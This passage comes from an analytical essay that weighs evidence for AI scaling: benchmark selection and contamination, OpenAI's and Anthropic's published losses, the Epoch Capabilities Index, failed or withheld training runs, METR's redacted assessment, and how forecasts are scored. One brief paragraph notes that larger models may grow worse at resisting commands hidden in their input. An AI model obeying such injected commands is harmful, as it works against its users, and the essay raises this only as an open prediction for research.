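| Pattern Match Suppression | Larger models can't break a pattern when told to | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP (PaLM) | Yes, with the original prompt | An example with reasoning |
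| TruthfulQA | Larger models repeat misconceptions | GPT-3 and its contemporaries | Partly | Mostly post-training |
| Counting with distractions | Longer reasoning lowers accuracy | Length of reasoning, not model size | Hardly appeared on the Prize's tasks | Shorter reasoning |
| Tower of Hanoi | Accuracy falls to zero | Number of disks, not model size | In both kinds of model tested | Asking for a program instead of a list of moves |
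| ARC-AGI-1 | Pretraining barely raises scores | GPT-3 to GPT-4.5 | Yes, for models that do not reason first | Reasoning, and training on its public puzzles |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Leading models score below 1% | Models of March 2026 (compute undisclosed) | No | Newer models and a harness that keeps their reasoning |

### How the choice of tasks tilts the evidence

The tasks in this table are not a random sample. The Inverse Scaling Prize paid people to find tasks on which larger models do worse. The ARC Prize Foundation aims each new version of its benchmark at the "residual gap" between AI and people, and is already preparing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027. A benchmark built from tasks that current models can't do will start with low scores however well scaling works, so a low score at launch is not evidence against scaling.

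A later rise in scores is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because once a failure is well known, developers can train models on similar tasks. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's own numbering of colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the numbering. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that ARC material was well represented in the model's training data. It also explains how a developer could have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, millions of times over. The new model would then do well because the puzzles were familiar, although the test is meant to measure how models handle unfamiliar ones.

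To find out how common flat and falling curves are, researchers need tasks that nobody chose for their difficulty. The 46 tasks that Lourie and colleagues re-examined come closer to meeting this requirement, and they include so many exceptions that any claim about all tasks must allow for them.

A critic can also avoid the bias by predicting which tasks larger models will still fail. McKenzie and colleagues made an incomplete prediction of this kind in 2023. They thought models would probably keep getting worse at resisting commands hidden in their input unless developers trained them to tell instructions from other text, but they didn't specify an amount of compute.

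## Frontier models: what published losses and capability scores show

Tasks chosen because models fail them are a poor guide to how fast the best models are improving overall. Two broader measures are pretraining loss and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Companies rarely publish pretraining loss for their leading models, but OpenAI released four years of its own figures in November 2026, and Anthropic followed in December.

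### OpenAI's thirteen losses

Pachocki thinks most methods in AI only harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, which is training a program to predict, and so compress, a huge body of data. To show how far this process had come, OpenAI released the log-perplexity, or loss, of 13 of its models, starting with GPT-3.5. It measured the loss in nats on a fixed sample of its own source code, using the base models, which have been through pretraining but not post-training.

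The company had a good reason to use private code, since text from the public web may already be in the training data. The developers of GPT-4.5, quoted in *GPT 4.5*, called the internal codebase their best source of unseen text and joked that "a model is its monorepo loss". (A monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code.)

The losses in the table come from overfeed.news, and the description of GPT-3.5 comes from *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026). The second column gives each loss as perplexity.

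| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5, the first ChatGPT, with fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | "Further transformative capabilities" (a forecast) |

Between the first ChatGPT and the model that produced new mathematics, average uncertainty about the next token fell only from the equivalent of 2.7 equally likely options to 2.1. These figures fit Branwen's argument that the last small reductions in loss require the most understanding, but they would be the same if most of the new ability had come from post-training.

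### The forecast at 0.68 to 0.70

In a comment quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, Yudkowsky wrote that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where" on OpenAI's graph. The first three rows of the table fit his claim, since they match abilities to losses after the fact. But the last row is a forecast, and it specifies a loss range and a fixed test text, which is more than Branwen offered in 2020.

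The prediction is still very hard to refute, because the best models gain new abilities every few months and many of these could be called "transformative". A supporter could count the first impressive result from a model with a loss of 0.69 as a success.

Suppose Pachocki instead listed ten tasks that no current model can do, and predicted that a model in this range would do at least five of them within a year of finishing pretraining, after a stated amount of post-training. If it did only two, the forecast would be wrong. The forecast would also be weakened if a model with a loss of 0.76 did the same five first, with more reinforcement learning, because the lower loss would not have been necessary for those abilities.

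OpenAI's other forecast is even harder to refute, because nothing that happens in 2027 could contradict it. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI says an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could "conceivably" come as soon as that year.

### Why the curve bends in 2026

Two days after OpenAI released the figures, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published an analysis of them. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. They left an unreleased internal model out of the fit.

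The ratio is less certain than it looks, because a line with one bend has four adjustable parameters and there are only about a dozen data points. METR later gave a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

One explanation is that research has sped up, perhaps because AI systems now do part of it. *Don't Worry About the Vase* takes the figures as further evidence that progress is accelerating and will probably keep accelerating.

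In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong member gw (2026) offers a more mundane explanation and calls it "the null hypothesis to beat". On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its compute supply kept growing. Around March 2026 it fixed the problem and applied the accumulated improvements and compute all at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the resulting model as two years of research coming to fruition together. If this explanation is right, the bend shows a company catching up, and the flat stretch before it needs explaining as much as the steep one.

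GPT-4.5 supports this account. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older, while GPT-4.5, the one much larger model of that period, had about the same loss as GPT-5.5. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, over a year before GPT-5.5. So even in the years when loss was otherwise flat, OpenAI could lower it by paying for a larger training run.

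The bend could also be a measurement artefact, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspects. GPT-4o used a different tokeniser from GPT-4, and OpenAI may not have corrected for the change. Suppose the old tokeniser cuts a piece of code into 100 tokens and GPT-4's loss on it is 0.91 nats per token, a total of 91 nats. If the new tokeniser cuts the same code into 95 tokens, a model that predicts it equally well has a loss of 91 ÷ 95, or 0.96. That apparent rise of 0.05 would cancel more than two years of progress at the old rate. An uncorrected change would therefore make the loss curve before 2026 look too flat, but it could not produce the steep fall since February 2026 unless OpenAI had changed tokenisers again.

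Ord also objected that newer models train on more code, so testing on code gives them an advantage. Ivanov measured the losses of open-weight models on code, web text and a third mixture, correcting for the tokeniser, and found that the three losses rose and fell together. This weakens the objection, although OpenAI may have shifted its training mixture more than the developers of those models did. OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small. Because every model was tested on the same sample, this affects the differences between models less than the measured loss of any one model, but a small sample could still happen to favour the newer models.

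New models will help show whether OpenAI was only catching up or its progress has lastingly accelerated. From GPT-3.5 in 2022 to the model at 0.76 in 2026, loss fell by 0.23 in about four years, roughly 0.06 a year. If OpenAI was only catching up, the rate should drop back towards that average once the backlog is gone, and loss should be near 0.70 a year after reaching 0.76. If the new rate lasts, loss should be near 0.60 by then. Both figures are approximate, because loss gets harder to reduce as it nears its floor and nobody outside OpenAI knows the floor for this code. But the gap between them is larger than the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

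### What the Epoch Capabilities Index measures

Benchmarks wear out. A test that separates the models of 2023 is too easy for those of 2026, and the tests that separate the models of 2026 would have given every earlier model zero. Epoch AI joins them into one scale with a method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It assumes that

expected score = σ(a · (θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A fitting program finds the values of θ, b and a that best reproduce all the known scores. On a benchmark with b = 150 and a = 0.1, the expected score is 12% for a model with θ = 130, 50% for one with θ = 150, and 88% for one with θ = 170.

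Epoch AI set its capability scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. The zero point and the size of each unit are therefore arbitrary, and a model that scores 160 is not twice as capable as one that scores 80 in any useful sense. No score on the scale marks general AI.

Epoch AI found that the best score has risen 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason before answering. The table compares some leading models' scores with a line that starts at o1-mini's score and rises 14 points a year. The last score in the table is from Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026.

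| Model | Released | ECI | Line of 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 137 | 137 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 140 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 145 | 144 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147 | 145 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154 | 153 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 167 |

The line tracks scores well for more than a year, then underestimates them by 7 points, or six months of progress. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Claude Fable 5.2 later in November, so the excess isn't limited to one company. Two models released within weeks of each other can't establish a faster trend, though they may be the start of one, and Epoch AI revises earlier scores as new results come in.

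The speed-up in 2024 is better established. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by fitting each to the data up to a cutoff date and checking how well it predicted the next six months. On ECI and two other measures, the best description was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

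Another analysis by Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out, so the timing only loosely fits the explanation that reasoning models caused it. The measures that show faster progress rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning is easiest to use because a computer can check the answers. Progress may have been slower on work that is harder to check.

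### Models with equal loss and unequal ability

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote the company's reply to OpenAI. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's own loss curve and praised loss as a research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning. According to Techkoll, Kaplan wrote that large-scale reinforcement learning had greatly improved ability, as measured by ECI among other things, with almost no change in loss.

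*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Epoch AI's own table lists o3 at 147, but the difference hardly matters here. At the frontier's usual rate, a 22-point gain takes more than a year and a half, but OpenAI released the two models 11 months apart.

Ivanov estimated how much capability improves without lower loss, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released over 18 months, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. He fitted a formula that predicts ECI from a base model's loss and its release date, and it accounted for 90% of the variation. Among models of equal loss, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models as a group. He therefore estimated that about half of the progress would continue if loss stayed constant, with a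 plausible range from 35% to 75%.

The improvement from GPT-4o to o3 was more than three times as fast as Ivanov's figure would suggest, probably because o3 reasons before answering and GPT-4o does not. The comparison therefore includes the one-off gain from reasoning, which all of Ivanov's models already had. His release dates also reflect everything besides loss that changed over time, including any extra training on material that resembled the benchmarks, so the 6.9 points are not purely the effect of better post-training.

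GPT-4.5 is the reverse case, a model with low loss and modest scores. It used ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow fitted a relationship between pretraining compute and benchmark scores to earlier models and found that GPT-4.5 scored on or above the predicted trend. The run therefore succeeded as pretraining, but it disappointed people because they compared the model with smaller ones that had received far more post-training.

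OpenAI could in principle have given GPT-4.5 the same treatment if competition had left it enough time. Epoch AI explains that scaling up post-training requires a lot of testing, which is slower and more expensive on a large new model, and good data, which takes time to collect. According to Transformer, training models to reason gave comparable gains for a while at a tiny fraction of the cost of a bigger pretraining run. A benchmark score from those years therefore depends heavily on where a company focused its effort.

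Loss can even be useless as a measure of ability. In Ivanov's example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity, however capable it is, because it gives zero probability to tokens that do occur. Developers have no reason to build such a model now, but they might if regulators set limits on loss.

### Two accelerations, two years apart

OpenAI's capability scores and loss began improving faster at different times. Its capability scores began to rise faster in 2024, when its loss was nearly flat. Its loss began to fall much faster in 2026, but METR found no matching break in ECI or in its own METR Capability Index. If pretraining loss tracked intelligence closely, the two changes should have come at the same time.

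METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offered an explanation in a short note on 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how well they use extra output tokens, for example to try an approach, check it and start again. Both skills raise benchmark scores, since the benchmarks let models write as much as they need. OpenAI may have improved its models' use of extra tokens in 2024 and 2025 and their text prediction in 2026, so that scores rose steadily throughout. METR calls this a possible explanation and reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

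This explanation would be fairly easy to test by making every model answer within a small, fixed number of tokens. If it is right, scores should then follow loss much more closely, barely rising between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and then climbing steeply in 2026.

One existing result points weakly in that direction. The fourth measure in Epoch AI's study, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration when reasoning models arrived. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, so the model has less to gain from trial and error. But the model can still reason at length before each attempt, and the data covered only about a year before reasoning models arrived, which may be too little to reveal an acceleration.

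Units can't fully explain the mismatch between loss and ECI. Neither measure has a natural scale, so stretching one axis can straighten a bend. But GPT-4o and o3 have about the same loss despite their different ECI scores, and no stretching of the loss axis can separate them.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, separates the ECI trend by company and finds that the 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models kept improving at their old rate until late 2025, when the rate roughly doubled, much as OpenAI's had. Many people attribute Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents that help with AI research. nostalgebraist asks why it shouldn't be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI got earlier. No one proposed agents as an explanation for OpenAI's speed-up, since the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

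Techkoll also reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss fell faster in 2026 too, though the change was less clear, partly because the curve had never gone flat. The two companies measured loss on different text, so these curves can't be used to tell which has the better base model.

### The missing axis

OpenAI and Anthropic plotted loss against time. A scaling law relates loss to compute, so these curves can't confirm or refute one unless we know how much compute went into each model. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) welcomed OpenAI's graph as evidence for that claim, but said he would love to see the same plot with training FLOPs on the horizontal axis.

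In a hypothetical example, three models released a year apart have losses of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.78. The law being tested is the 2020 scaling law, in which ten times more compute lowers loss by about 10%.

| Model | Measured loss | Compute, first case | Predicted loss | Compute, second case | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Second | 0.88 | 1.6 | 0.88 | 10 | 0.81 |
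| Third | 0.78 | 20 | 0.78 | 100 | 0.72 |

The graph of loss against time is the same in both cases, although the law is exactly right in the first and has failed twice in the second. In the first case, the curve bends only because the company spent little in one year and a lot in the next.

OpenAI could settle this for its own models. In 2023 it had a fitted curve that correctly predicted GPT-4's loss on internal code. Extending that curve to GPT-4.5 and its successors, and comparing it with each model's actual loss, would test the loss version of the hypothesis on the largest models in existence. Outsiders know the ratio of compute for GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, but two models are not enough to test a power law, because one can be fitted to any two points.

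Even if compute were on the axis, the models would differ in their training recipes. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure how much that matters. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public model recipe and a public collection of training text typical of the time. They trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They could not use loss, because a model has an advantage on test text that resembles its own training data. OpenAI's curve has the same weakness wherever the share of code in the training data changed.

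A model trained on the 2025 text could reach a given score with a twelfth of the compute needed with the 2019 text. Six years of changes to the model and its training procedure cut the compute needed by a factor of only 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they are equivalent to roughly 44 times as much compute. Under the 2020 exponent, that increase would lower a loss of 0.91 to 0.76, which is the same as the fall from GPT-4 to the model that produced new mathematics. The match is a coincidence, since the years, text and model sizes differ, but it shows that loss can fall this much without a larger training run.

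The later collections helped because people had chosen the text better, not because there was more of it. By Chinchilla's ratio, a run of 10^19 FLOP needs about 6 billion tokens, and the 2019 collection already had about 9 billion. The gain counts for Amodei's version of the scaling hypothesis, which lists the quality of data alongside its quantity, and against the version in which developers only have to make everything bigger.

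The experiments used about a thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's compute. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection of training text matters less for large models, which have room to learn from poor text as well as good. They also think their method underestimates the benefit of changes to the models, many of which were meant to keep very large training runs from breaking down. Such a change saves no compute at 10^19 FLOP, but a run of 10^26 FLOP might be impossible without it.

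### Where this leaves each version

The evidence slightly strengthens the loss version. By 2025, some people believed that pretraining had stopped producing gains. OpenAI then used far more compute, and loss fell. If it had not fallen, that would have been strong evidence against the loss version. The result rules out a complete stop at the scales OpenAI has reached, but the curve could still have begun to flatten, because better data and methods could hide the flattening. The years of little improvement are not evidence against the loss version either, if OpenAI was not training much larger models during them.

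GPT-4.5's result is the useful one for testing the task-score version, because it relates scores to a known increase in compute. The ECI trend is very steady, but it relates scores to dates. Over the same period, developers added compute, improved their data and learned to train models to reason, so the trend would support a forecast that scores will keep rising but doesn't show that scale is the cause. An average over many benchmarks also can't test the all-tasks version, because it can rise while scores on some benchmarks fall.

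The new-abilities version now has a numerical range, 0.68 to 0.70, but no list of abilities. GPT-4o and o3 are evidence against any form of this version in which pretraining loss alone determines what a model can do. They don't contradict the finding that base models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, because the difference between GPT-4o and o3 came mostly from training after pretraining.

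The evidence counts most against Branwen's strong hypothesis, which held that larger networks of the right design would be enough. From 2023 to late 2025, OpenAI, the company most committed to scaling, made most of its progress with base models that were hardly better than GPT-4. Amodei's sufficiency version easily fits this history because it counts reinforcement learning as a known method. It would have fit less well if capability scores had stopped improving when OpenAI's loss did.

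## What is not published: closed models and failed training runs

OpenAI chose the 13 models whose losses it published, and outsiders can't tell what it left out. Most evidence about very large models has the same problem, because only a few companies can afford the largest training runs and they decide what to release. If a run disappoints, the company can give the model a more modest name, delay it or drop it.

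### Ten runs, of which five are published

Suppose companies train ten very large models and record a forecast of each one's loss beforehand. The invented figures below give the gap between the measured loss and the forecast, in per cent. A negative number means the model did better than forecast.

−2, −1.5, −1, −1, −0.5, 0, +2, +3, +4, +6

Six of the ten runs met their forecasts, so the true success rate is 60%. If the companies publish only the best five, every published number will be correct, but readers will see five successes out of five. They will also conclude that large models beat their forecasts by an average of 1.2%, although loss across all ten runs was on average 0.9% worse than forecast.

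Selective publication also makes each reported success weaker evidence. One person might think large runs meet their forecasts 90% of the time, and another might think 40%. Five successes in five runs, chosen without regard to the results, would favour the first view by about 58 to 1 (0.9^5 ÷ 0.4^5). But if the five are the best of ten, we know only that at least five of the ten succeeded. That is almost certain on the first view and has a 37% chance on the second, so the evidence favours the first view by less than 3 to 1.

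If a lab publishes five successful training runs and readers know that it did ten, they can work out that between 50% and 100% of the runs succeeded. Without the total, the five successes might have come from fifty attempts.

Companies sometimes publish unfavorable results. OpenAI reported the one group of programming problems on which its GPT-4 forecast was clearly wrong. But GPT-4 was a success overall, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company would have published the forecast if the model had failed.

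### The reports of disappointing models

In November 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. Its sources said Orion was better at language but not consistently better at programming, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*. Bloomberg then reported, in an article republished by NDTV, that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all seeing diminishing returns.

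Meta had similar trouble in 2025 with Llama 4 Behemoth, a model with nearly two trillion parameters. Meta announced the model in April, while still training it. In May the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had delayed the release, and in July the New York Times reported that the company's AI leaders had discussed abandoning the model.

| Model | What the company said | What unnamed sources said |
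|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Orion | Declined to comment; released the model in February 2025 as GPT-4.5 | It missed the desired performance, and its coding suffered from a lack of code to train on |
| Google's next Gemini | It was "pleased with the progress" | The model was not living up to internal expectations |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus | It still planned a release but gave no date; it had removed "coming soon" from its website for marketing reasons | The model beat the older Opus, but by less than its size and cost should have brought |
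| Meta's Behemoth | It already beat GPT-4.5 on several science and mathematics tests | Engineers were struggling to improve it enough to justify a release |

None of these sources said a model's loss had come out above its predicted curve. They were disappointed by coding ability, value for money, or an improvement smaller than the previous one. That last comparison is misleading for Orion. OpenAI staff quoted in *GPT 4.5* said each whole number in a GPT model's name stood for about 100 times more compute, but Orion had only ten times as much as GPT-4, so the scaling law predicted a smaller improvement.

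*Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* adds that, according to anonymous staff, Orion had already matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through its training. Finishing the run only quadrupled the compute, which lowers loss by about 6% under the 2020 formula, so the early match does not show that progress then stalled.

Behemoth was a weaker test of scale than its name suggests. Meta said that the model used 288 billion of its parameters for each token and that the training data for the Llama 4 family exceeded 30 trillion tokens. If Behemoth trained on 30 trillion tokens, the run took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, only about 30% more than Llama 3.1 405B, even though Behemoth had about five times as many parameters in total.

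### Why Orion disappointed

More is known about Orion than about the other three, because OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5 and its staff later discussed the training run in a public video. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that it beat GPT-4o on science and mathematics questions but scored below o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on both. The announcement gives neither the model's loss nor its compute.

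Accounts of what OpenAI had expected from GPT-4.5 conflict. In *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, Kahn (2025) reports that two unnamed former employees said the model, code-named Orion, was originally meant to be GPT-5 but never improved enough across the board to justify that name. Mark Chen, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told the newsletter Big Technology that the company can predict how much a model will improve with ten times more compute and better efficiency, and that GPT-4.5 "aligns with what 4.5 would be".

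Both accounts could be true. OpenAI may have hoped that better methods would make up for the missing compute, and the model may still have performed as the scaling law predicted. A forecast published before training would have shown which expectation, if any, the model failed to meet.

A failed scaling law is the explanation with the least support. In the video, OpenAI's staff said that test loss was still predictable. OpenAI had an interest in saying so, but no source has offered a loss figure that contradicts the claim, and tmychow found that the benchmark scores were on trend.

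The run certainly had engineering faults. It needed more chips than OpenAI had in any one cluster, so the company spread the training over several. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a summary of the video, says that the team started with unresolved problems and that hardware failed often in the early stages. Several faults that looked unrelated came from one bug in a simple summation function in PyTorch, the open-source software OpenAI was using. The bug caused a crash only once every hundred or thousand steps, so the team could easily have dismissed it, but engineers found and fixed it during the run. If a fault like this had corrupted the training without crashing it, the loss might have come out too high even if the scaling law was right.

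The best-supported explanation is a shortage of data. Two of Bloomberg's sources blamed Orion's weak coding partly on a lack of code to train on. OpenAI's staff later said in the video that, starting with GPT-4.5, they were "much more data bound" for some kinds of data. Such a shortage is evidence against the view that more compute alone would keep producing better models, but it does not refute the scaling law.

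A month and a half after releasing GPT-4.5, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model. The page *GPT 4.5* calls the model a nail in the coffin for scaling laws, though it also quotes staff who said the loss was predictable. Price is a simpler explanation for the withdrawal. Kahn reports that GPT-4.5 cost 15 to 30 times as much to use as GPT-4o, and OpenAI had warned on the day of release that it might not keep offering such an expensive model to developers.

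### When companies hide successes

Outsiders often take a delay or a silence for a failure. Siegler, in *The AI Wall*, read the 2024 reports as a sign that all of OpenAI's competitors were hitting the same wall, though he expected the plateau to be temporary. Marcus described "converging evidence" that the core hypothesis behind generative AI might be wrong, which included a post by someone who ran an algorithmic trading company. Marcus clearly labelled the post a rumour, but an unverified rumour adds little to reports that already rely on unnamed sources. The reports may not be independent either, since The Information and Bloomberg could have spoken to some of the same people about Orion. People also have little reason to contact a journalist about a training run that goes to plan.

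Companies also have reasons to keep their successes secret. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, whose capability scores were well above the earlier trend, it credited the gains to human research. Its evidence included interviews with the researchers. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic as saying this was the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details were sensitive. Without those details, outsiders can't work out how much of the jump came from scale.

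Unreleased models can also change the apparent rate of progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress was otherwise no faster than before. An earlier estimate put Anthropic's recent progress at about 1.7 times its former rate. Including newer internal models raised the estimate to 1.9, and a single jump no longer fitted the data.

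Safety rules can give a company a further reason to understate its progress. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and considered it more likely too high than too low, but called a factor above 2 plausible. The public version was defensible but omitted this uncertainty. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but said that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

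### METR's redacted assessment

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring it requires evidence from inside the companies. METR could examine such evidence between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what its staff could see, which included pretraining metrics, training compute, the scores of internal models and forecasts of a future model's metrics. That is most of what a proper test of the loss version would need.

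METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The public evidence for this is Anthropic's version of the ECI, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. A reader with only these numbers could reasonably believe that the pace of progress had barely increased or that it had nearly tripled.

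METR's judgement also rested on evidence that readers cannot see. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its scientific judgement as well as its honesty.

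This matters most for Mowshowitz's report that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. The finding bears directly on scaling because critics of scaling predict such diminishing returns, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Even the full analysis might not isolate the effect of scale, because METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the recent acceleration.

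### What companies could disclose

A company could make its forecasts checkable without giving away its methods. Before a large run, it would write down the predicted loss, the margin of error, the test text and the planned compute. It would then publish a cryptographic hash of the document, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents but would no longer match if the document changed. After the run, the company would release the document. OpenAI published its GPT-4 forecast only after the forecast had succeeded. Marin recorded its forecast before the result, but for a much smaller model.

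A public list of these hashes would also provide a count of abandoned runs, because everyone could see which documents the company never released. It would discourage companies from lodging several forecasts for one run and revealing only the best. Companies would have to agree on a minimum size, such as 10^25 FLOP, and register every run above it at the start. Otherwise, a company could call any failed run a trial afterwards. OpenAI's staff mentioned "a number of very large de-risking runs" before GPT-4.5 but did not say how many.

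A company could publish loss against compute without revealing how much compute it has. In the formula L = E + A · C^(−a), changing the unit of compute changes A but not the floor E or the exponent a. The company could therefore give each run's compute as a multiple of its smallest run, and outsiders could still test whether the curve held. OpenAI did nearly this for GPT-4, but the losses published in late 2026 came with dates instead of compute. Rivals would still learn from relative compute how quickly the company's methods improve with scale, so some companies may object.

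Someone also has to check that the list of runs is complete, which requires access to a company's computing records. Outside evaluators already have some access to unpublished material. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what was withheld from the public. Such access did not stop METR from finding in May 2026 that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too small a sample (METR, 2026). But METR has admitted that its practices would not hold up against a developer that tried to manipulate a review.

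Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, asks evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that readers can form their own views and judge the evaluators' work. Six weeks later, an assessment of Anthropic by METR, where Cotra works, fell well short of this standard because of redactions. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

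The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes the most radical proposal as part of a plan for the United States and China to regulate advanced AI jointly. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, explains that anyone could see the training code, designs and scaling curves that any AI researcher can see, and could run the same experiments. Failed runs would then be as visible as successful ones. Without such an agreement, a company that opened its research would give its rivals the information that Anthropic had METR remove.

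## Forecasts tied to a date or an amount of compute

A registered forecast of loss would be a good test of scaling, but companies rarely publish one. Most public forecasts instead name the year in which AI will be able to do some kind of work, or the amount of compute this will take. (Pachocki, unusually, tied his to a level of loss.)

Forecasts tied to a date or an amount of compute are the riskiest predictions based on the scaling hypothesis. A forecast that general AI will exist by the end of 2030 could be plainly wrong in four years. But such a forecast also relies on more auxiliary assumptions than a predicted loss curve does, including the price of chips, the amount of investment and the pace of research. If the date passes without the predicted result, we have to work out which assumption failed before we can count the failure against the scaling hypothesis.

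### How to score a forecast

A forecast needs resolution terms, which state what has to happen, by when, and who decides whether it has. It also needs a probability, because a forecaster who says only that something "could" happen can't be wrong.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, admits to having given AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by December 2027. In September 2026 AI solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is usually

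(probability given − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Todd's score is (0.07 − 1)², or 0.86. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

Under this rule, forecasters get the lowest average score by reporting the probability they believe. If the true chance was 7%, a forecaster who gave that figure would average 0.065 over many such questions, compared with 0.070 for one who said 0% and 0.082 for one who said 20%. Events with a 7% chance happen about once in 14 times, so one bad score doesn't prove that the forecast was unreasonable.

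The resolution terms can affect a forecast's score as much as the probability does. Todd notes that formal validation of the solution could take several years. If the question had been whether a prize committee would accept a solution by December 2027, the answer might well be no, in which case the same 7% forecast would score 0.005.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra wrote the best-known forecast of this kind in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. She asked when developers would be able to afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. As Scott Alexander explains in *Biological Anchors*, she estimated how much computation a human brain does, then how much compute it would take to train a neural network that did the same amount.

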